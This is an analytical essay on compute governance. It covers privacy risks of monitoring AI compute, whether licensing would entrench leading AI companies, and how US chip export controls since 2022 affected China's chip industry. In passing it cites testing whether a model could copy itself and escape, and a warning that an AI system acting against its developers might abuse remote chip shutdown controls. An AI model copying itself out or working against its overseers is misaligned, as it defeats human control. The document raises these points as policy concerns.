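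### Personal privacy

Sastry and colleagues accepted that almost any record of what people compute might reveal something private. They cited 2023 criticism by Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, and Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, on the danger to civil liberties. They also drew on Thierer's work for a broader objection, that digital technology had produced so much economic growth largely because people could try things without asking permission, so making them ask for access to compute could be costly.

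Proponents mainly replied that small users would be exempt. Sastry and colleagues noted that the know-your-customer rule in the US executive order applied only to foreign customers who rented enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP. They said this would cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual or university laboratory would spend. They understated the cost, because their own assumptions, an H100 rented at $5.60 an hour and running at 30 percent of its top speed, give more than $500 million for 10^26 FLOP and about $100 million for a run the size of GPT-4's.

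If the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP and price-performance doubles every two years, an individual with $100,000 won't be able to buy that much computing power for about 25 years. The rule would therefore hardly affect ordinary people, except the owners and managers whose home addresses a cloud company would have on file. Egan and Heim pointed out that those people's companies would already have these details ready for their banks.

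The reply is much weaker if a government keeps lowering the threshold in order to hold back a fixed capability. On Heim's assumptions about algorithms and hardware, the compute needed for that capability would cost $100,000 after about eight years instead of 25. Wiblin raised this problem in the June 2023 interview, saying that regulation of supercomputers might turn into regulation of medium-sized computers and one day of laptops, which people might find unacceptable or unworkable. Shavit had already ruled out that last step, writing that policing what individuals did on their own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

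So proponents did answer the worry about personal privacy for rules that follow the frontier, but not for a lasting ban on some capability.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Exempting small users does not protect the secrets of the large companies that the rules are meant to cover. By 2023 the leading AI companies no longer said how much compute they used, and in some of them only a few employees knew. A rival who learned the figure could estimate fairly well what a similar model would cost to build.

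A regulator that collected reports from all of these companies would know more about the state of AI than any one of them. Sastry and colleagues wrote that this would make its files "a uniquely attractive target" for commercial and foreign spies. An official who left for a job at an AI company would also take valuable knowledge along. Sastry and colleagues accepted that mandatory reporting could therefore undermine its own purpose by helping dangerous capabilities spread.

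The recommended safeguards were to ask for less information, send it through secure channels and let few people see it. These ordinary precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Countries face the same problem when they inspect each other, especially at military data centres. Shavit suggested taking chips to a neutral site so that inspectors would not have to enter the data centre.

### The confidentiality of the cloud

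Cloud companies sell computing to customers who want to keep their work private, even from the provider. Heim gave Wiblin and Harris the example of Netflix, which rents its computers from Amazon even though Amazon runs a rival video service. Netflix can do this because Amazon cannot see its work. Some cloud companies offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to read a customer's data.

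Egan and Heim expected a strong backlash from industry against any rule that seriously weakened this protection, and compared the problem to the 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI. They also feared that if the United States acted alone, the customers who cared most about privacy would move to countries with looser rules. They therefore wanted to rely on facts that a cloud company already had, such as the number and type of chips, how they were connected and how long the customer used them. The company would not look at anybody's code or data.

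This protects customers well, but the regulator learns much less. Running a popular model can take as many chip-hours as training a new one, and a customer's own account of its purpose is hard to verify. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) suggested in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that internet traffic could help distinguish the two uses, because a cluster that serves the public has constant traffic, whereas a training cluster usually reads its data from nearby storage.

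Ansari reports that programs have since identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But if one job in 100 on a general-purpose cloud is AI training and the program is wrong 5 percent of the time either way, it will flag 95 training jobs and 495 others out of every 10,000 jobs. About five out of six flagged jobs would then not be AI training. The problem is smaller on clusters of AI chips, where training is more common. However, nobody had systematically tested such programs against customers who were trying to mislead them.

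Better technology does not remove the tradeoff between monitoring and confidentiality. The more accurately a cloud company can tell from the outside what its customers are doing, the less confidentiality those customers have, even if the company never reads their data.

### What a later government might do

Good safeguards against leaks don't help if the government itself is the danger. Shavit designed his inspections to check many kinds of rules, including rules about training data. His example was a check for code that exploits security flaws. A program that can search training data for such code can also search it for banned political writing. Cryptography can stop inspectors from learning more than a rule requires, but the rule itself may be bad.

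Shavit gave two reasons why abuse would be limited. The inspections could not prevent anyone from training small models, and the arrangement depended on the continuing consent of those inspected. The second reason is sound for countries, which can leave a treaty, but less convincing for companies, because their own governments can punish them for refusing. Shavit himself mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

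Know-your-customer checks could also expand. Egan and Heim saw them as a "flexible foundation" for later rules, such as requiring customers to follow safe development practices before they get large amounts of compute. They also discussed combining their scheme with a 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, so that cloud companies would do light identity checks on customers in general and thorough ones on the largest. Supporters can reasonably call this adaptable, but to a civil libertarian it looks like a scheme for a handful of companies that already allows for checks on everyone else.

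The banking rules that inspired the scheme grew over time. US regulators barely enforced them from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reporting. Congress later added more requirements, and by 2022 financial companies in the United States were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to comply with rules against financial crime. Checks on compute might not grow in the same way, but the small number of customers affected at the start is a poor guide to how many the checks would eventually cover.

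Mechanisms that can switch chips off carry greater risks than monitoring. Heim wanted the police to have a direct line to cloud companies so that an AI system causing harm could be stopped quickly. Sastry and colleagues discussed building remote control into the chips themselves, but warned that hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use it to disable computers. They thought remote control might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

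### Which safeguards existed?

Proponents offered four kinds of protection, which were at very different stages of development in 2023. Exempting consumer hardware required only a carefully written rule, not new technology. It would leave nearly all chips unmonitored, since very few are AI chips.

Collecting only chip-hours and customers' identities was nearly as practical. Ansari, who rated 20 proposed mechanisms in 2026, judged that billing records could be used immediately and know-your-customer checks in the near term. The main difficulty was coordination, because each cloud company sees only its own customers. Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic method that lets companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. The method already existed, but competition law might have prevented rival companies from sharing even this much.

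The more ambitious uses of cryptography were research hopes. Sastry and colleagues imagined a system that would send the regulator "a single bit of information" showing whether a company had complied, and nothing else. They added the condition "if feasible and secure". Shavit's inspections would have come close to this, but he listed several problems that nobody had solved:

- No known method could reliably tell a genuine training transcript from a forged one.
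- Chips could not distinguish AI training from other heavy calculations, such as climate simulations, so some of them would have to go unmonitored.
- Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many of them without the necessary security features.

Heim also told Wiblin and Harris that a company might be able to prove it had trained a certain model, but it would also have to prove it had not used its remaining chips to train a second one. He called this an open research question. He was more hopeful about chips that help a company prove what it has done than about chips that detect forbidden work and stop it. Nvidia had once tried the second approach with graphics processors that slowed down when they detected mining of one cryptocurrency. It worked for a while, but users eventually got around it. Heim thought detecting AI training would be harder because nobody knows what future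 AI systems will look like.

Legal safeguards were the only protection aimed directly at abuse by governments. Sastry and colleagues wanted the law to limit what regulators could ask for and whom they could ask, and they also listed judicial review, whistleblower protection, internal watchdogs and public reports. A legislature could have adopted these familiar tools without waiting for any research. But the paper covered them in only a paragraph, much less space than it gave the mechanisms they were supposed to restrain. It recommended putting them into statute "if possible". This matters because a president can easily revoke safeguards that exist only in an executive order. President Trump revoked the order behind the first US reporting rules in January 2025.

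### The discussion that Wiblin postponed

The June 2023 interview shows how early proponents treated the subject. After a long conversation about chips that record their own use and a "compute bank" that would hold the world's largest clusters, Wiblin acknowledged that some listeners would worry about authoritarianism, abuse of power and surveillance. He called these issues "super-important" but said they had needed to put them "to the side" and would return to them in another interview. He thought people had to understand how the mechanisms might work before they could weigh them against other concerns.

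Heim agreed that some of the mechanisms would enable a surveillance state "to some degree" and said people had to be very careful. He also said he was not claiming that a compute bank was a good idea. His one substantive reply was that the proposals concerned only AI compute, not all computing, which he thought largely addressed the worry.

Keeping a three-hour interview to one subject was reasonable. But the order Wiblin suggested has a drawback, because the design of a monitoring system largely determines how a government can abuse it, and leaving a capability out of a chip is much easier than removing it later. Shavit's paper, published three months earlier, had at least made privacy a design requirement.

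By early 2024 proponents were more direct about the danger. Heim and colleagues wrote that compute governance could infringe on civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and that "some things are better ungoverned". They repeated the guardrails from the longer paper but did not say which things they meant or work out where monitoring should stop.

### From cloud records to the chips themselves

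The monitoring system that critics feared did not exist by spring 2026. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute. None had an independent technical way to check them.

Researchers have continued to work on mechanisms inside the chip. One design adds thousands of tiny circuits that count down an allowance of computation and stop the chip when the allowance runs out. Another puts a separate guard processor between the chip and the outside world. A third reuses counters that Nvidia's H100 already has for measuring performance. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that widespread use would take another four years.

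A counter reveals much less than Shavit's snapshots, because it records only how much a chip has calculated. But if the chip stops when its allowance runs out, whoever issues the allowances has power over every owner. A mechanism that is good for privacy can therefore still be dangerous in the hands of a bad government.

US proposals for location checks, which would require exported AI chips to confirm where they are, have led to a similar dispute. A chip's location doesn't reveal what work it does, but Nvidia has objected publicly, and China has complained about alleged back doors, hidden features that would give outsiders access to a chip. Whether or not the complaints are justified, a foreign buyer has reason to ask how it can be sure that a chip that reports its location has no back door.

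Shavit had suggested in 2023, as part of an answer, that chip companies publish the designs of the security components that control what firmware a chip will run. Governments that distrusted each other could then look for back doors themselves. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had already agreed to adopt one such open design, called Caliptra. But a buyer who has studied the design still has to trust that the chip matches it, a problem Shavit considered too large for his paper to solve.

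## Would control of compute entrench the largest companies?

Proponents tried to protect small users by aiming their rules at the few companies that train the largest models. In May 2023 the head of one of these companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing system. Critics suspected that licensing would protect the largest companies, even though it was meant to restrain them.

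### Altman's request for a licence

*Senate Hearing 118-037*, the U.S. Senate's official record of the hearing, shows that the request was closely tied to compute. When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make, Sam Altman of OpenAI began with an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Altman said the amount of compute would be the easiest measure, though he preferred a list of capabilities. He added that a compute threshold might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient.

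Altman told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, because start-ups could not handle the same burden. But when Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said that having few companies at the frontier had dangers as well as benefits, including that there would be fewer to watch.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, supported licensing at the same hearing but warned of regulatory capture. He said rules might achieve little while burdening small companies so heavily that only big ones could cope. Senator Josh Hawley thought industries usually ended up controlling the agencies that regulated them, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

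Marcus, who sat next to Altman, also said that Altman's fears about AI were plainly sincere. But a sincere request can still benefit the person who makes it, so it is more useful to ask how a licence would affect competitors.

### Licences and competition

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that governments could not enforce a licensing requirement and that trying to do so would make AI more dangerous.

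They first argued that people with bad intentions would train without a licence, so a government would have to monitor data centres, which gets harder as training gets cheaper. Their example was Falcon, a capable open-source language model trained on 384 A100 chips for 60 days, at a cost they put at under $1 million. The run took about 553,000 chip-hours, which would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the cloud prices they quoted, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour. Their figure is therefore right only if the price was near the bottom of that range, but even $2.3 million is a small fraction of what GPT-4 cost.

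Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that licensing only the most powerful models might be more practical, but thought it would still require extraordinary government powers and gain a few years at most. Heim had said much the same about how long control of compute would last, so here they and the proponents mainly disagreed about whether a few years justified such powers.

They argued that licensing would make the AI industry more concentrated. A few companies already stood to profit from AI, and under licensing only a few would be able to build the best models. Thousands of apps might then share the same security flaw. Employers who screened applicants with the same model might all reject the same person. The companies behind the most popular chatbots could influence people's opinions and decide what chatbots were allowed to discuss. Licence holders could also dismiss their critics as outsiders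 who knew too little about AI.

These fears are reasonable, but most of them arise whenever many people rely on a few models, whether or not licensing is the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, GPT-3.5, came to be used in thousands of apps without any licensing requirement. Their argument also needs evidence that a licence would keep out competitors who would otherwise succeed.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gives an example from broadcasting. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. Broadcasting licences originally came with conditions meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry gradually got the government to weaken or drop them. Licence holders kept their protection from competitors, became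 rich and used their wealth to gain political influence.

The history shows that the conditions attached to a licence can weaken while the holder keeps the privilege. It is less useful for predicting how many companies would get an AI licence. Radio regulators have to refuse some applicants because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other. An AI agency could, in principle, license every developer that met its standards.

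### Can an unenforceable rule shut out competitors?

Narayanan and Kapoor's two claims seem to conflict. If developers can ignore a licensing rule, it is hard to see how the rule protects the companies that obey it.

Both claims can be true if they apply to different developers. A start-up needs investors, staff and paying customers, and would struggle to find them for an illegal model. A criminal group or a hostile government needs them much less. A licensing requirement could therefore stop the start-up without stopping the others. Similarly, only FCC licence holders could legally broadcast radio, but the commission still had to send out vans to find pirate stations, including one that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic.

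Compute controls could entrench the largest companies even if they only work for a few years. Suppose a government can enforce a licensing rule for three years, until cheaper training makes it unworkable. The rule would delay a dangerous capability by only three years, but in that time the licence holders may have gained customers and data that a newcomer can't easily match.

Critics cannot consistently claim, though, that a licence would have no effect on safety and a huge effect on competition. A licence would limit the best models to a handful of companies only if the government actually stopped everyone else from building them. Training a frontier model costs so much that most of those who might try are companies with investors and a reputation to lose, and these are the developers most likely to obey. A licence that shut them out would therefore also control much of the training that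 proponents worried about. Critics can still argue that a licence would exclude honest competitors and miss some dangerous developers.

### Who gets to use the best models?

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, worried more about political power than about competition. His essay, published on 10 July, grew out of a critical review of the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most capable models.

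He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose AI model will never help someone do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still use the full model, change its weights and get its help in building the next one. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they gain a growing advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them.

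Howard expected people without access to do whatever they could to get it. Some would steal the weights or bribe an employee. Others would train their own models, since many large companies and most governments could afford the $100 million or so it took to train one like GPT-4. People who wanted power would look for jobs at the companies with the models or at the agency that granted the licences. He thought such a large imbalance of power could end in violence.

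Howard argued that if progress in AI levels off, licensing is unnecessary and may help a few companies, but society could tolerate that. He thought licensing would do the most damage if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the future its supporters had in mind. He preferred open models, which would let experts everywhere look for threats and develop defences. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI and secure equipment such as DNA printers instead of restricting the world's computers.

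Howard's point about insiders is a good one, and it is more pressing because proponents hope that leading companies would use their head start to protect everyone else. That plan would leave the best models with a few companies and rely on them to behave well. A licensing agency could require these companies to give outside researchers access, but controlling compute does not ensure that it would.

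Other parts of the essay are less consistent. Howard's list of the "haves" includes organised crime and anyone who downloads stolen weights. That prospect is frightening, but it would not do much to concentrate power in a few companies. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because only its use does harm. Yet he thought that thieves could easily copy a finished model, and rules on use will not restrain thieves, which is why proponents wanted to act during training. An open model also reaches attackers and defenders at the same time, so whether it makes society safer depends on which of them it helps more.

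### The compute divide

Under Howard's remedy, someone would still have to pay to train open models, and by 2020 there was evidence that AI research was already moving towards those who could pay.

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, examined 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They wanted to know how research had changed after 2012, when AlexNet's success persuaded researchers to train neural networks on graphics processors. To estimate what would have happened without this shift, they built a comparison group from conferences in fields it had hardly affected, such as software engineering. The table shows how many more or fewer papers each group published than this comparison implied:

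| Group | Change per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 5 fewer |

The increase was large, since the companies had averaged 23 papers a year at each computer science conference. Ahmed and Wahed called the gap in access to computing power between large companies and less prestigious universities the "compute divide".

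Ahmed and Wahed did not show that compute was the only cause of the gap. The shift in 2012 also made large datasets and trained researchers more valuable, and big companies had more of both. Between 2004 and 2018, large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities. Ahmed and Wahed linked part of the gap to compute by analysing the words in papers, and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either group of universities. This suggests that compute played a part, but doesn't separate the effect of chips from that of data or talent.

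The divide opened years before anyone proposed licensing large training runs, so licensing cannot have caused it. This supports the proponents' reply that concentration comes mainly from the cost of training.

In September 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023). The report described a market in which a few companies already decided who could get compute. Start-ups usually needed a deal with a cloud company that might also compete with them. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI and was its only cloud provider, and Amazon had taken a stake in Anthropic worth up to $4 billion.

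Nvidia had similar power over the cloud companies. H100s were scarce, and Nvidia gave smaller providers such as CoreWeave priority over Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were all designing their own chips or planning to. Nvidia also invested $100 million in CoreWeave, which then borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s. CUDA, the software that most AI developers had learned to use with Nvidia's chips, also made it harder for customers to switch. Few companies could afford to start manufacturing chips, since a new factory cost more than $20 billion, up from about $7 billion in 2017.

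Government rules that leave this market unchanged may limit how the dominant companies use their compute but still leave them in control of it. Vipra and Myers West wanted competition authorities to change the market. They suggested separating cloud companies from chip design and from AI development, requiring them to treat all customers equally, and blocking mergers early. The US Federal Trade Commission had already opposed Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, another chip designer.

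Proponents instead proposed using control of compute to give more of it to others. Sastry and colleagues listed redistributing AI development within and between countries as a possible use of compute governance. Public provision of compute is one version of this, though Vipra and Myers West warned that it might just mean renting from the same cloud companies.

### How far a high threshold helps

Sastry and colleagues agreed that greater central control over large amounts of compute "carries serious risks", citing Howard. They wrote that companies might try to use the power of the state for their own ends. As a safeguard, they again relied mainly on exempting small users, with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that was meant to apply the rules only to large companies.

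Exempting training runs below a compute threshold works well for rules that cost a fixed amount to follow. Suppose tests, audits and lawyers cost a developer $10 million. That would add 2 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, roughly the price of 10^26 FLOP at the cloud rates of the time. It would add 50 percent to the cost of a $20 million run, which the threshold exempts.

But the exemption protects only companies that stay small. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier has to cross the threshold eventually, and Howard pointed out that a licence would then be an obstacle. A reporting requirement would be a minor obstacle for a company that has already raised $500 million, but an agency can delay or refuse a licence, perhaps on the advice of experts from the companies that already have one.

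The exemption also covers fewer training runs if the threshold falls, as Altman thought it might. In the earlier example of holding back a fixed capability, the limit fell from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. If price-performance doubles every two years, a training run at the new limit would cost about $7 million. Many start-ups could afford such a run and would need a licence for it. The proponents' answer to the worry about competition therefore works for high reporting thresholds, but not for licences that apply to ever smaller training runs.

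### A supply chain that suits regulators

Proponents warned about concentrated power, yet they listed a concentrated supply chain as one of the four properties that made compute governable. A government that relies on dealing with only a few companies has a reason to keep the number small. If a dozen companies made the best AI chips, buyers would have more choice and lower prices, but regulators would find it harder to count the chips. Altman's remark about having fewer companies to watch follows the same logic.

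Sastry and colleagues noticed part of this problem. They wrote that control over computation as a whole was fairly widely distributed, but added in a footnote that the supply chain for AI chips and large data centres was not. The companies in it did not seem to be using their position for political purposes, "though perhaps they will in the future". Sastry and colleagues did not say whether governments should make the supply chain less concentrated if that would make compute harder to govern.

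A regulator can benefit from having few chip makers without needing few AI developers, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears. If three factories supplied three hundred developers, a government could still count the chips as they left the factories. Most of AI Now's proposals fit this arrangement. A cloud company that has to treat all customers equally can still check who they are, and separating it from its AI business removes a reason to favour its own models. The conflict remains for proposals that would bring in more chip makers or gather frontier development in one place.

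Sastry and colleagues discussed two proposals of the second kind. One was a joint international project to build the most capable models, which they warned might waste the creativity of the market unless many others could build on the results. The other, the shared "start switch" for risky training runs, could spread power because no company could go ahead alone, but it would also give each veto holder power over technical progress.

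### The market without licences

The United States never introduced the licence that Altman had asked for. Brookings noted that President Biden's executive order did not require developers to have one. The critics' main prediction, that licences would entrench the companies that held them, therefore remains untested.

The chip market stayed concentrated without licensing. In late 2025, Nvidia still received most of the money spent on AI chips. Google has begun to sell its own chips, but it can use them more cheaply than its customers can, so one of the advantages that worried Vipra and Myers West remains.

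Frontier models are a more mixed case. Training the largest ones has become even more expensive, which keeps the number of leading developers small. But the best open-weight models trail the leading models by only a few months, so a business that wants a good model without depending on OpenAI or Google can download one. That is much closer to what Howard wanted than to what he feared, though it depends on a few well-funded companies continuing to give their models away.

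## Did the October 2022 controls strengthen China's chip industry, as critics predicted?

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the best AI chips to China. Critics, many of them in the chip industry, predicted that China would respond by building its own chips and that American companies would lose the sales that paid for their research. If they were right, the controls would also weaken compute governance more generally, because the United States and its allies could not control a separate supply chain in China.

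### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, announced the rules on 7 October 2022 in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Some covered AI chips, and others covered the equipment for making advanced chips.

The controls applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. They also covered computers containing such chips and goods meant for Chinese supercomputers. They extended to certain chips made abroad, so a chip could be covered even if TSMC made it in Taiwan. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), the government also added a new category of controlled software.

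The equipment controls targeted Chinese plants that made advanced chips. Manufacturers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means more tightly packed circuits.

| Type of chip | Plants covered |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which do calculations | 16 or 14 nm and below, with three-dimensional transistors |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nm and below |
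| NAND flash, used for storage | 128 layers or more |

The US government would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned plants, and would decide case by case for plants owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to help these plants develop or make chips. China could still make older chips, which are used in cars, household electronics and many weapons.

The official reasons for the controls were mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China used advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, also mentioned "military-civil fusion", China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. This helps explain why the controls covered the whole country and not just military buyers.

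The controls also had a broader aim. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) reports that officials linked the rules to a speech by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. By that standard, the controls could succeed even if China's chip industry grew, as long as it stayed far behind.

### What people expected

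Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, warned that China would develop its own chip-making machines if it couldn't buy them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said much the same about chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, worried about losing Chinese revenue that helped pay for research. Other critics doubted that allies would join in, or expected China to retaliate by withholding minerals.

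The companies stood to lose a lot of business in China. According to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), Nvidia held about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, and China once provided 13 percent of its revenue. This interest is a reason to treat their predictions with caution, but the companies also knew a good deal about what their customers might do next.

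Others expected the controls to work. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* on 11 October 2022. He wrote that a ban on chip sales alone would send Chinese buyers to local suppliers, but that the new rules also restricted the machinery and expertise those suppliers needed.

Jordan Schneider, then an analyst at the Rhodium Group, said later that month that recreating the supply chain without American technology would cost "hundreds of billions of dollars." He explained that only a handful of companies in the world could do each step, and that a country shut out of any one step couldn't make the chips.

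Huang and Schneider could both be right, since Huang was talking about what China would try to do and Schneider about how hard it would be. A forecast that China will eventually make its own chips is difficult to refute. It is more useful to ask how soon China could make them, how many it could make, and how good they would be.

Critics who doubted that allies would follow were wrong about the two countries that mattered most, because the Netherlands and Japan later introduced restrictions of their own. The United States had consulted its allies but acted before they adopted similar rules. This was a problem mainly for the equipment controls, because ASML is Dutch and several other important toolmakers are Japanese. Foreign companies have also continued to take American rules seriously. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and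 Taiwanese chip makers suspended some shipments to China after new US restrictions in November 2026.

### More customers for Huawei

Within a year of the controls, Huawei was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), the company earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025 and expected about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. Nvidia still supplied most of the AI chips used by Chinese cloud companies in late 2024, but by May 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share of the Chinese market at zero.

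The October 2022 controls did not stop China from making advanced logic chips. SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer, makes Huawei's Ascend 950PR with a 7-nanometre-class process, which is much more advanced than the 16-nanometre threshold in the rules, and does so without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

Huawei has also gained software support, which helps it compete with Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips and software. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access for this work but did not offer it to Nvidia or AMD. Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 on their clouds within hours of its release.

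This looks very much like what Huang predicted, but the scale is still modest. Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for all of 2026 is about a fifth of the $60 billion that buyers worldwide spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

### Not enough chips

Huawei's main problem is that it can't make enough chips. It aimed to produce about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted, and the price rose by about 20 percent. In September, according to Inc. Russia, it raised the price of a related chip, the 950DT, by 60 percent and blamed a shortage of components. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) describes the company's "candid admission that supply cannot keep up".

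One cause is low yield. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does with comparable technology. Huawei's earlier 910C chip is also harder to make because it joins two pieces of silicon. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relays a Bloomberg report in which anonymous sources said Huawei planned to make 600,000 of these chips in 2026. That was twice the previous year's output, but Nvidia reportedly sold roughly one million H20s, a chip it designed for China, in 2024.

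SMIC aims to increase production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and then to 500,000 by 2030. If it succeeds, the current shortage may be temporary. More wafers would also partly make up for poor yields, though at a higher cost per chip.

Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's, so it connects many of them into what it calls super-nodes. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) gives Huawei's own figure of more than 1,000 super-nodes built with the 910C. Huawei says these can match systems made with advanced Nvidia chips. But replacing one fast chip with several slower ones uses more chips, which Huawei is short of.

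Huawei has promised a new generation each year from 2027 to 2029, each about twice as fast as the one before, for an eightfold gain in three years. Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and the GB300 implies that Nvidia's chips become nearly six times as powerful every three years. If Huawei keeps to its schedule and Nvidia maintains its past pace, the gap between their chips will narrow by only about a quarter by 2029.

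Leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly for inference, according to Inc. Russia. But DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. So far, China has built a chip industry that can supply part of its demand, but it hasn't replaced the chips it lost access to.

### What Nvidia lost

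Nvidia's results don't support the fear that losing Chinese sales would leave American companies short of money for research. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent at least $48 billion on its AI chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that the whole Chinese AI market would be worth $50 billion in 2026. Even if Nvidia had won all of it, a year of Chinese sales would have brought in only about as much as its AI chips already did in three months.

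Nvidia would presumably have earned more without the controls. But its chips were scarce in 2023, so when it couldn't sell to one customer, it could often use the same factory capacity to supply another. The trade association's argument would be stronger in a slump, when companies struggle to find other buyers.

It may also apply better to companies outside the AI boom. The equipment makers could still supply Chinese plants that made older chips, so they kept part of the market. But if Wennink was right and China learns to make its own machines, the equipment makers could eventually lose that business too.

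### The American reversals

US policy changed often after 2022. The table follows the account in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*, with details of the H20 from Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | It tightens the rules to catch chips designed to fall just below the limits |
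| January 2025 | The Biden administration extends the licence requirement worldwide |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration stops sales of the H20 |
| May 2025 | It says it will not enforce the worldwide requirement |
| July 2025 | It allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | The administration requires licences for five more countries |

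The H200 decision adopted much of Huang's argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to worry that broad restrictions were speeding up China's work on its own chips. They hoped that selling the H200 while holding back newer models would slow this work and preserve the American lead.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that followed in January 2026. Officials would review each application individually instead of refusing by default. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for domestic use, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips passing through the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 percent tariff.

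Washington then approved far more chips than Beijing let in. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing data published by a congressional committee. That is more than Huawei planned to make of its main AI chip in all of 2026. But Khaleej Times reported that by mid-May Nvidia had delivered no H200s to the roughly ten approved Chinese companies, partly because Beijing had discouraged them from buying.

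Some sales did go through later. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. By then, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

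This was a fairly direct test of Huang's claim that selling American chips would weaken Beijing's incentive to make its own, and the early results count against it. The chips held in Hong Kong equaled 80 percent of Huawei's planned output of the 950PR, and Beijing kept them out during a shortage, apparently to protect demand for Chinese chips. However, the test came three years after the first controls. By then Beijing had seen Washington ban sales, allow them and ban them again, and had good reason not to depend on American suppliers. The outcome therefore doesn't show how China would have behaved if sales had never stopped.

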